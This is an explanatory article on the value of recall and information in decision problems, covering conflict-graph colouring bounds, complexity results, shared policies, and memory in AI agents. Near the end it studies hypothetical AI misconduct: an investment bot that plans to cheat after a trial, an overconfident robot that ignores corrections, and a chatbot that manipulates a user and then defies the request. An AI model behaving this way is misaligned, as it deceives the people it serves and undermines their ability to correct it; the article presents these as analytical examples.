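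Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. An increase from 0.5 to 1 is a ratio of 2, but adding 9 to both values makes it an increase from 9.5 to 10, a ratio of about 1.05. Keeping records gains the pig breeder 2 kroner, a ratio of about 1.003.

### A limit set by chance

If a tree has no chance events, a single agent can choose the best leaf in advance and plan every action on the way to it. The value of recall is then 1, unless the agent is absent-minded.

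With chance events, a deterministic policy may reach any of several leaves. Suppose the best policy with perfect recall can reach m leaves. At least one of them contributes 1/m or more of that policy's expected utility, and the forgetful agent can always take the actions that lead to that leaf. Perfect recall can therefore multiply the best expected utility by at most m.

The ratio can reach this limit. Suppose one of n pumps is leaking, and a technician must name it in the morning and again in the evening. The technician earns 1 only if both answers are right. The technician sees the leak in the morning but by evening has forgotten both the leak and the morning's answer. The best expected utility is 1 with recall and 1/n without it, so the value of recall is n.

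### The largest ratio over all payoffs

In their 2026 paper, Berker and colleagues fix the tree and the information sets and take the largest ratio over all non-negative payoffs. They allow any kind of extra information, not only recall. This is useful when a designer has to decide what an agent may know before the agent's exact objective is settled, as with a privacy rule. If the largest ratio is 2, an agent without the information can still get at least half of what it could get with it.

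They calculate the largest ratio from graphs of conflicting outcomes, which are not influence diagrams:

1. Choose a deterministic policy for the better-informed agent, and draw a point for each leaf that the policy can reach.
2. Draw a line between two leaves if their paths pass through the same original information set but take different actions there. No deterministic policy of the less-informed agent can reach both.
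3. Find the graph's fractional chromatic number.
4. Do the same for every other deterministic policy of the better-informed agent, and take the largest result.

In an ordinary colouring of a graph, each point gets one colour, and neighbouring points get different colours. In a fractional colouring, each point gets b colours from a palette of a, and neighbours have no colours in common. The fractional chromatic number is the smallest possible value of a/b.

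The paper's simplest example, adapted from the economist George Akerlof, is a buyer deciding whether to buy a used car at a fixed price. The car is equally likely to be good or bad. With an inspection, the buyer can buy a good car and decline a bad one. Without it, the two cases belong to one information set, where getting the same outcomes would require different actions. The graph is therefore two points joined by a line, and because these points can't share a colour, the fractional chromatic number is 2.

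This ratio results when either of those outcomes has a payoff of 1 and all others have a payoff of 0, since the buyer's expected payoff is then 1 with the inspection and 0.5 without it. Other payoffs give a smaller ratio. For example, if buying a good car is worth 3, declining any car is worth 1 and buying a bad car is worth 0, the inspection raises the best expected utility from 1.5 to 2, a ratio of 4/3.

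### Why colouring gives the answer

All the leaves with a given colour are compatible, so the less-informed agent has a policy that can reach all of them. Suppose it picks one of the a colours at random and follows the policy for that colour. Each leaf has b of the colours, so the agent reaches it at least b/a times as often as the better-informed agent. Its expected utility is therefore at least b/a times the better-informed agent's, whatever the payoffs. At least one of the policies does as well as this average, so the ratio can't exceed a/b.

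Berker and colleagues use an equivalent definition of the fractional chromatic number to show that some payoffs reach this limit. Each leaf gets a non-negative weight, and no compatible set of leaves may have a total weight above 1. The fractional chromatic number is the largest total weight that all the leaves can have under this rule. Berker and colleagues take weights that reach this total and set each leaf's payoff to its weight divided by the probability of the chance events on its path. The better-informed agent then earns the total weight, while the less-informed agent earns at most 1.

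The exact probabilities therefore don't affect the largest ratio, as long as they are positive. If 90% of the cars are good, and the utility is 1/0.9 for buying a good car and 10 for declining a bad one, the best expected utility is still 2 with the inspection and 1 without it.

If a graph contains a line, its fractional chromatic number is at least 2, so the largest ratio is either 1 or at least 2. For the pig breeder's tree it is at least 2, although the actual payoffs give a ratio of only 1.003.

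### Five pumps in a ring

The value of recall need not be a whole number. The smallest example in the 2026 paper uses a cycle of five points, which one can picture as five pumps in a ring with a valve between each neighbouring pair. One pump is leaking, and each is equally likely to be the one. A technician learns which pump is leaking, then visits the two valves beside it and must turn both towards it to earn 1. At each valve, the technician knows which valve it is but has forgotten which pump is leaking and any valve visited earlier.

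With recall, the technician always earns 1. Without it, the technician must choose a fixed direction for each valve. Two neighbouring pumps share a valve, which can't point both ways, so no policy works for both. At most two of the five pumps can have both valves pointing towards them, so the best expected utility is 2/5 and the ratio is 5/2.

The colouring below shows that no other payoffs for successful repairs give a larger ratio.

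| Leaking pump | Its two colours |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, D |
| 2 | B, E |
| 3 | A, C |
| 4 | B, D |
| 5 | C, E |

Neighbours in the ring, including pumps 5 and 1, share no colours. There are five colours in total and each pump has two, so a/b is 5/2. An ordinary colouring would need three colours. If the technician with recall deliberately turns some valves the wrong way, the resulting graph has no extra lines, so its fractional chromatic number can't be higher.

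The general limit set by chance is a ratio of 5 here, but the actual ratio is 2.5. Berker and colleagues use the same construction to turn any graph into a decision problem whose value of recall equals the graph's fractional chromatic number.

If the agent already has perfect recall, the value of perfect information, where the agent sees everything that has happened so far, is always a whole number. The largest ratio is then the size of the largest set of reachable leaves in which every pair conflicts.

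### The cost of calculating the ratio

Finding the largest ratio is hard even when the whole tree is available. For perfect information under perfect recall, deciding whether the ratio reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. Given the right policy for the better-informed agent, one can quickly check a "yes" answer, because the conflict graph for a given policy is easy to analyse. But nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds the answer. The hardness proof encodes the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets to cover as many items as possible. GPT 5.5 Pro found the construction.

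For recall without absent-mindedness, the conflict graph can be any graph, so even checking a given policy is hard. The problem is to decide whether there are payoffs and a policy with recall such that every policy without recall does sufficiently worse. Berker and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems with this "there is … such that for every …" form. This makes it strictly harder than the problem for perfect information, unless the two problems' levels in the hierarchy turn out to be the same.

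It is NP-hard even to guarantee an estimate of the value of recall within a factor slightly smaller than the square root of the number of leaves. Calculating the value of perfect information takes polynomial time if the size of the information sets has a fixed limit.

The value of recall is hard to calculate even when the payoffs are fixed. The best expected utility with perfect recall can be computed in polynomial time, but the 2024 paper shows that computing the ratio is still NP-hard, because the best policy with imperfect recall is hard to find. Choosing which few memories to restore for the greatest gain is also NP-hard, even with an oracle that instantly gives the best expected utility for any tree.

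In practice, one can look for a policy that no small change improves. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared methods for finding such policies on 61 problems. Regret matching, a family of methods that already works well in large two-player games, consistently outperformed standard methods such as projected gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. A policy found this way may not be the best one, so dividing by its expected utility gives only an upper bound on the value of recall.

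### Why the graph tests are so much cheaper

By contrast, Shachter's d-separation algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the influence diagram, which is usually much smaller than the tree. With 20 two-valued variables, the tree can have 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million.

Part of the difference is that a yes-or-no question is easier to answer than a question about size. On a tree, too, one can quickly determine whether the largest ratio exceeds 1 by looking for two leaves that a single policy can reach with the extra information, but that no single policy can both reach without it.

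The two approaches also cover different sets of problems. A graph criterion applies to every problem with the same arrows, however many values the variables have. The ratio for a tree assumes a fixed number of values, but the payoff can depend on everything that happened, including variables with no arrow to the utility in the influence diagram. The table shows how this difference affects the value of remembering the leak when there are two tag colours.

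| Pumps | Payoff can depend on | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two | leak and shutdown | 1 |
| Two | leak, tag and shutdown | 2 |
| Any number | leak and shutdown | no limit |

In the first row, the tag can convey the leak perfectly, so memory adds nothing. For the second row, suppose the technician earns 1 only for hanging a red tag and shutting down the right pump. With memory, the technician can always hang a red tag and earn 1. Without memory, the best expected utility is 0.5. The ratio between these two utilities is the one that the conflict graphs give, but this example needs an arrow from the tag to the utility, which the tag diagram does not have. The graph criterion covers the problems in the third row.

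A designer who knows only which variables affect which others can use the graph criteria to rule out worthless observations. The designer needs a tree to put an upper bound on the loss from withholding the remaining observations, and that bound may be higher than necessary if the designer knows that the payoff doesn't depend on some variables.

### When recall makes an agent worse off

Recall cannot hurt a single agent that follows an optimal policy, but it can hurt an agent that improves its policy one decision at a time. In one example from the 2024 paper, when the agent has no recall, there is only one policy that cannot be improved by changing a single decision, and its payoff is 1. With recall, there is a second such policy, and its payoff can be arbitrarily close to zero. Under this second policy, the agent avoids a situation in which it would act badly, so correcting only the bad action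 does not raise the payoff.

With two players, recall can hurt even an agent that plays optimally, because the other player may respond to the agent's recall. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers Alice a free trial before it handles her money. The payoffs below are from one case of their example.

| Outcome | Bot | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| The bot cheats during the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
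| The bot cheats after the trial | 3 | 0 |
| The bot never cheats | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, so it must cooperate with the same probability p both times. If Alice accepts the offer, the bot's expected payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1. The bot therefore never cheats, and Alice accepts. The bot earns 2 and Alice earns 1.

If the bot remembers the trial, its best plan is to cooperate during the trial and then take the money. Alice expects this and walks away, which leaves the bot with 0 and Alice with 0.1. The bot would be better off if it could not remember the trial, provided that Alice knew this.

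## AI agents with bounded memory or a shared policy

Some AI agents are designed to forget. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) repeats an example of a driving assistant that takes over when a human driver makes a serious mistake. The assistant has to judge how good the driver is, but it is not allowed to store information about the driver. Many copies of one program may also run at once, each without access to the others' observations. These copies share one decision rule, and none of the tests so far allow for that sharing.

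### A robot that takes suggestions

In the earlier example from van Merwijk and colleagues, known as a supervision problem, a robot sees only a human's current suggestion. They take the human's way of making suggestions as fixed, so the human is part of the environment. Let Θ be what the human wants, S the state of the environment, H the suggestion and D the robot's action. A version with two actions has these arrows:

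- Θ → H₁, Θ → H₂, Θ → U₂ and Θ → U₃
- S₁ → H₁ and S₂ → H₂
- S₁ → S₂ → S₃, D₁ → S₂ and D₂ → S₃
- S₂ → U₂ and S₃ → U₃
- H₁ → D₁ and H₂ → D₂

The test keeps the arrow H₁ → D₁. The known set is {D₁}, and the path H₁ ← Θ → U₂ is active because what the human wants (Θ) affects both the suggestion (H₁) and the reward (U₂). The test also keeps H₂ → D₂, because the path H₂ ← Θ → U₃ is active.

The diagram is insoluble because the path Π₁ → D₁ → S₂ → H₂ ← Θ → U₃ is active at D₂, so the best way to interpret the second suggestion can depend on the rule for the first action. A suggestion can still have value, as we saw directly in the earlier model of a human who always wants the same action.

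In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human also acts on the world, which adds the arrows H₁ → S₂ and H₂ → S₃. Van Merwijk and colleagues find that the human's action can again have value for the robot. They connect this to an earlier claim by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that such a robot has an incentive to learn.

The extra arrows also give the robot a second reason to watch the human. Suppose the robot already knows what the human wants and sees the current state. In the supervision problem, the known set for H₁ → D₁ is {Θ, S₁, D₁}, which blocks every path from H₁ to a utility, so the robot can ignore the suggestion. In the cooperative problem, the path H₁ → S₂ → U₂ is still active. For example, if the two have to carry a table and the human picks an end at random, the robot needs to see which end is free, even though it knows where the table should go.

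A robot that is wrongly confident about what the human wants may ignore suggestions too. Carey notes that this limits how well instructions can correct its errors. Suppose the human wants either 0 or 1 and suggests the right one 80% of the time. A robot that starts out 95% sure that the human wants 0 is still about 83% sure after hearing "1", so it chooses 0 whatever the human suggests. The graph is the same for a robot that starts out less sure.

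### Adding memory or sight of the state

Suppose there are three steps, and the human wants the robot to choose 0 at every step or 1 at every step, with equal probability. Each suggestion is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The state records the robot's last action, and the robot earns 1 for each action that matches what the human wants. In every version below, the robot earns an average of 0.8 for each of the first two actions, but its average reward for the third depends on what it knows.

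| What the robot knows at the third step | Best expected reward for that step |
|---|---|
| Current suggestion | 0.8 |
| Current suggestion and state | 0.848 |
| All three suggestions | 0.896 |

A robot that remembers all three suggestions goes with the majority. It overrides the third suggestion when the first two both disagree with it, which happens 16% of the time, and it is right in 80% of those cases. Remembering the first two suggestions also reduces the value of hearing the third from 0.3 to 0.096. Giving the robot a memory therefore makes it more accurate but less obedient to the latest suggestion.

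In the middle row, the robot sees the state at every step but has no other memory. At the second step, the state shows its first action, which copied the first suggestion. If the second suggestion disagrees, both actions are equally likely to be right, so the robot can choose 0 whenever they disagree without lowering its chance of being right. At the third step, a state of 1 then means that both earlier suggestions were 1, which outweighs a new suggestion of 0. If the state is 0, the robot follows the new suggestion. The state thus serves the same purpose as the printed note in the pump example.

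Seeing the state does not make the diagram soluble, because the meaning of this note depends on the robot's earlier rule. In the two-action diagram, the path Π₁ → D₁ ← H₁ ← Θ → U₃ is open at D₁ because the robot sees S₂, which D₁ affects. Remembering every past state and suggestion does make the diagram soluble, even if the robot forgets its own actions, because the states it has seen show everything those actions can still affect. The test then keeps the arrow from the first suggestion to the second action, so the theorem guarantees that remembering that suggestion can have value.

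### Assuming a memory that the agent lacks

An analyst who assumes perfect recall may wrongly conclude that a system can ignore a proxy for a protected attribute. Suppose a lender's system receives an applicant's savings figure (X) and checks it against the application form (D₁, with payoff U₁). The system then deletes the figure to protect the applicant's privacy. Later it receives the applicant's postcode (W) and approves or declines a loan (D₂, with payoff U₂). Ethnic group (A) affects both savings and postcode, but only savings affect repayment.

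The relevant path is W ← A → X → U₂. If the system remembers the savings, X blocks this path and the test removes the arrow W → D₂. If the system has deleted the savings from its memory, the path is active and the arrow stays.

Suppose applicants come from two ethnic groups of equal size and live in one of two postcodes. In group 1, 80% of applicants have high savings and 90% live in the first postcode. In group 2, the figures are 20% and 10%. Within each group, savings and postcode are independent. Applicants with high savings repay and the others do not. The system earns 1 for each correct decision.

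| | Savings remembered | Savings deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected payoff with the postcode | 1 | 0.74 |
| Best expected payoff without it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Approval rate for high savers in group 1 | 100% | 90% |
| Approval rate for high savers in group 2 | 100% | 10% |

The approval rates are for the best policy that can use the postcode. Deleting the savings makes the postcode worth 0.24, and the system then treats applicants with the same savings very differently. Some research on fairness also assumes perfect recall. Carey notes that a method by Nabi and colleagues for choosing fair policies assumes recall of all past events.

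The same assumption can lead an analyst to conclude that an agent has no use for stored notes. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how its model Claude replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary it writes itself. Developers can keep recent turns word for word and write their own instructions for the summary if the default summary omits something a later turn needs. Claude can also keep files outside the context window with a memory tool that Anthropic announced in 2025.

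Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, calls this kind of summary "lossy by design" and warns that it can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. In the guide's example, an agent reads eight research reviews of about 41,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Without pruning, the reviews make up 96% of its context at the end of the task.

In an influence diagram, the reviews are an early observation, and writing a note about them is a decision. As with the technician's note, the test rules out any value for this note if the reviews are still available at every later decision, but not once a summary has replaced them. The summary is also a decision if training shapes how the model writes it, but it is a chance variable if a separate, fixed program writes it.

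An agent can also free up space by clearing old tool results, such as the text of a file. It still has a record that it opened the file, so it can open the file again. If the file hasn't changed, a note about it is worth no more than the effort of rereading the file.

An agent's memory can also be present but unreliable. Models reportedly recall details less accurately as the context window fills, even when the text is still in the window. An arrow from the original text to a later decision would overstate what such an agent can use, so it may be better to draw the arrow from a noisy copy of the text.

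Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, make memory one of the agent's choices. Their agent is a consumer who sees how much money is available but not whether a change in income is permanent. In one version, the consumer remembers nothing between periods. In another, the consumer chooses what to store in a single bit. In a third, the consumer chooses how accurate the memory is and pays more for greater accuracy. They contrast this with the usual way of solving problems with hidden states, which assumes that the agent retains what it has learned in its beliefs.

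### One rule for every decision

An agent that forgets can still use a different rule for each decision. An agent that applies one fixed rule to its current observation has less freedom, because it must treat two steps the same way if they look the same.

The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver passes up to two junctions. Leaving at the first pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving on past both pays 1. The junctions look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether one has already gone by. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is

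4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest when the probability of continuing is p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so the driver does better by randomising. If a sign at each junction gave its number, the driver could continue at the first, leave at the second and get 4.

| | One shared rule | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|
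| Best expected payoff without signs | 4/3 | 4 |
| Best expected payoff with signs | 4 | 4 |
| Value of the signs | 8/3 | 0 |

With separate rules, the driver can plan to continue at the first junction and leave at the second, so the signs have no value. In the influence diagram, J₁ and J₂ are the signs, and the arrows are J₁ → D₁ → U and J₂ → D₂ → U. D₁ blocks the only path from J₁ to U, and D₂ blocks the only path from J₂ to U, so the usual test deletes both observations. The test is unsound when the decisions share a rule, because the observations are then worth 8/3 to the driver.

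The soundness proof fails because it relies on the agent ignoring a nonrequisite observation by pretending that it always has the same value. The driver would have to pretend that the sign reads "1" at the first junction and "2" at the second, which is impossible with a single rule that does not depend on the signs.

The same problem arises for copies of a program. Tewolde and colleagues describe a recommender system that tries out different content on many phones, which cannot communicate during the day. If the phones all follow the same deterministic rule, they show everyone the same content and the designers learn very little. Suppose there are two phones and two kinds of content, and the payoff is 1 if the phones try different kinds. Choosing at random gives an expected payoff of 0.5, as in the earlier game that rewards two different actions. Numbering the phones would raise this to 1,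 but each phone's number would be nonrequisite by the usual test.

Sharing also makes good policies harder to find. The driver may use the rule twice, so the payoff contains p², a term that cannot arise with separate rules. Tewolde and colleagues show that with shared rules, the expected utility can be any polynomial. Deciding whether an agent can reach a given expected utility is NP-hard even if all its decisions share one rule and the decision tree is three levels deep.

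### Forgetfulness and absent-mindedness in a graph

An ordinary influence diagram does not show whether two decisions share a rule. Fox and colleagues show this with mechanised graphs, which give every variable an extra parent for the distribution that governs it. For decisions, these parents are the rule nodes Πᵢ from the solubility test. A forgetful agent has a separate rule node for each decision. An agent is absent-minded if one rule node has arrows to several decisions, each drawn independently from that rule. Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same possible actions and observations, so an analyst who adds a sign at one of the driver's junctions must also add one at the other.

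Drawing the shared rule as a node, Π, also reveals the path J₁ → D₁ ← Π → D₂ → U, which the usual test misses and which is active when D₁ is known. A test that included such paths would keep the signs, but it would need a separate proof that it is sound.

Fox and colleagues use these graphs to study games, where both kinds of imperfect recall can prevent an equilibrium from existing. An equilibrium here is a set of policies, with independent randomisation at each decision, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

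In one example of forgetfulness, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if the choices match, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they differ. But Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers it. If his two choices disagree, he loses 1.

If Alice were predictable, Bob would beat her and she would want to change her choice. So in any equilibrium Alice must randomise, which she will do only if Bob is as likely to choose heads twice as tails twice. If he chooses heads with probability p the first time, he must therefore choose heads with probability 1 − p the second time. His choices then disagree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 0.5, so his expected payoff is at most −0.5. But he could get at least 0 by always choosing heads or always choosing tails, whichever does better against Alice, so no equilibrium exists.

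Bob could solve this problem by tossing a coin before the game and using the result for both decisions. Fox and colleagues call this a mixed policy and represent the coin as a new node with arrows to both decisions. A coin that affects only the agent's own decisions has no value when there is no opponent, like the poster that the film star sees on both nights. Against Alice, it makes Bob unpredictable while keeping his two decisions consistent.

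In the example of absent-mindedness, Bob decides whether to turn over a coin that starts heads up, and may face the same decision again without knowing it. He incurs a penalty if he first leaves the coin and then turns it. He has to randomise to be unpredictable, but if he draws independently from the same rule both times, he will sometimes incur the penalty. He would do better by always turning the coin or always leaving it, but then Alice could predict him.

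Every game of this kind has an equilibrium if the players can use mixed policies. For the driver, however, a mixed policy is worse than randomising independently at each junction. Choosing one action in advance and repeating it at both junctions gives an expected utility of at most 1, compared with 4/3.

Fox and colleagues also count an agent as absent-minded if it reuses a memoryless policy at every step of a game that moves between states. If such a game goes on forever, it may have no equilibrium in these policies, but an equilibrium always exists if the agents can use a different rule at each step.

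### Predicting what an AI system will do

The graph tests describe only optimal policies, even when an agent has a separate rule for each decision and the graph has the right memory arrows. If the lender's system remembers an applicant's savings, it can ignore the postcode and still be optimal, but a system that has learned from too few applicants might rely on the postcode anyway.

The graph also has to be correct. Carey notes that designers often know which arrows to draw because many follow from how they built the agent and its objective. In other cases, nobody knows enough about the environment to draw them. Designers can also easily misjudge what an agent remembers. Clearing a language model's old tool results leaves its earlier comments in place, so a fact it quoted from a cleared result can still affect its later decisions.

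Other people and systems can add connections that the graph does not show. Carey points out that if another player observes the agent's policy and responds to it, a single-agent test could wrongly rule out an incentive. In the supervision problem, this could happen if the human changes how they make suggestions after learning how the robot uses them.

If a test keeps an observation, the observation could matter, but the test doesn't establish how likely this is or whether the agent would respond as the designer wants. In Carey's example, a chatbot's user is equally likely to value the conversation or not, and then asks the chatbot to continue or stop. The user's utility is 1 for continuing a conversation they value, −1 for continuing one they don't, and 0 for stopping. The chatbot can manipulate the user before the request, which reverses what the user asks for.

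Suppose the chatbot maximises the user's utility. If it can't see the request, the best it can achieve is 0. If it can, it can achieve 0.5 either by leaving the user alone and obeying, or by manipulating the user and then doing the opposite of what they ask. Seeing the request is therefore worth 0.5, and both policies respond to it, but this doesn't guarantee that the chatbot obeys.
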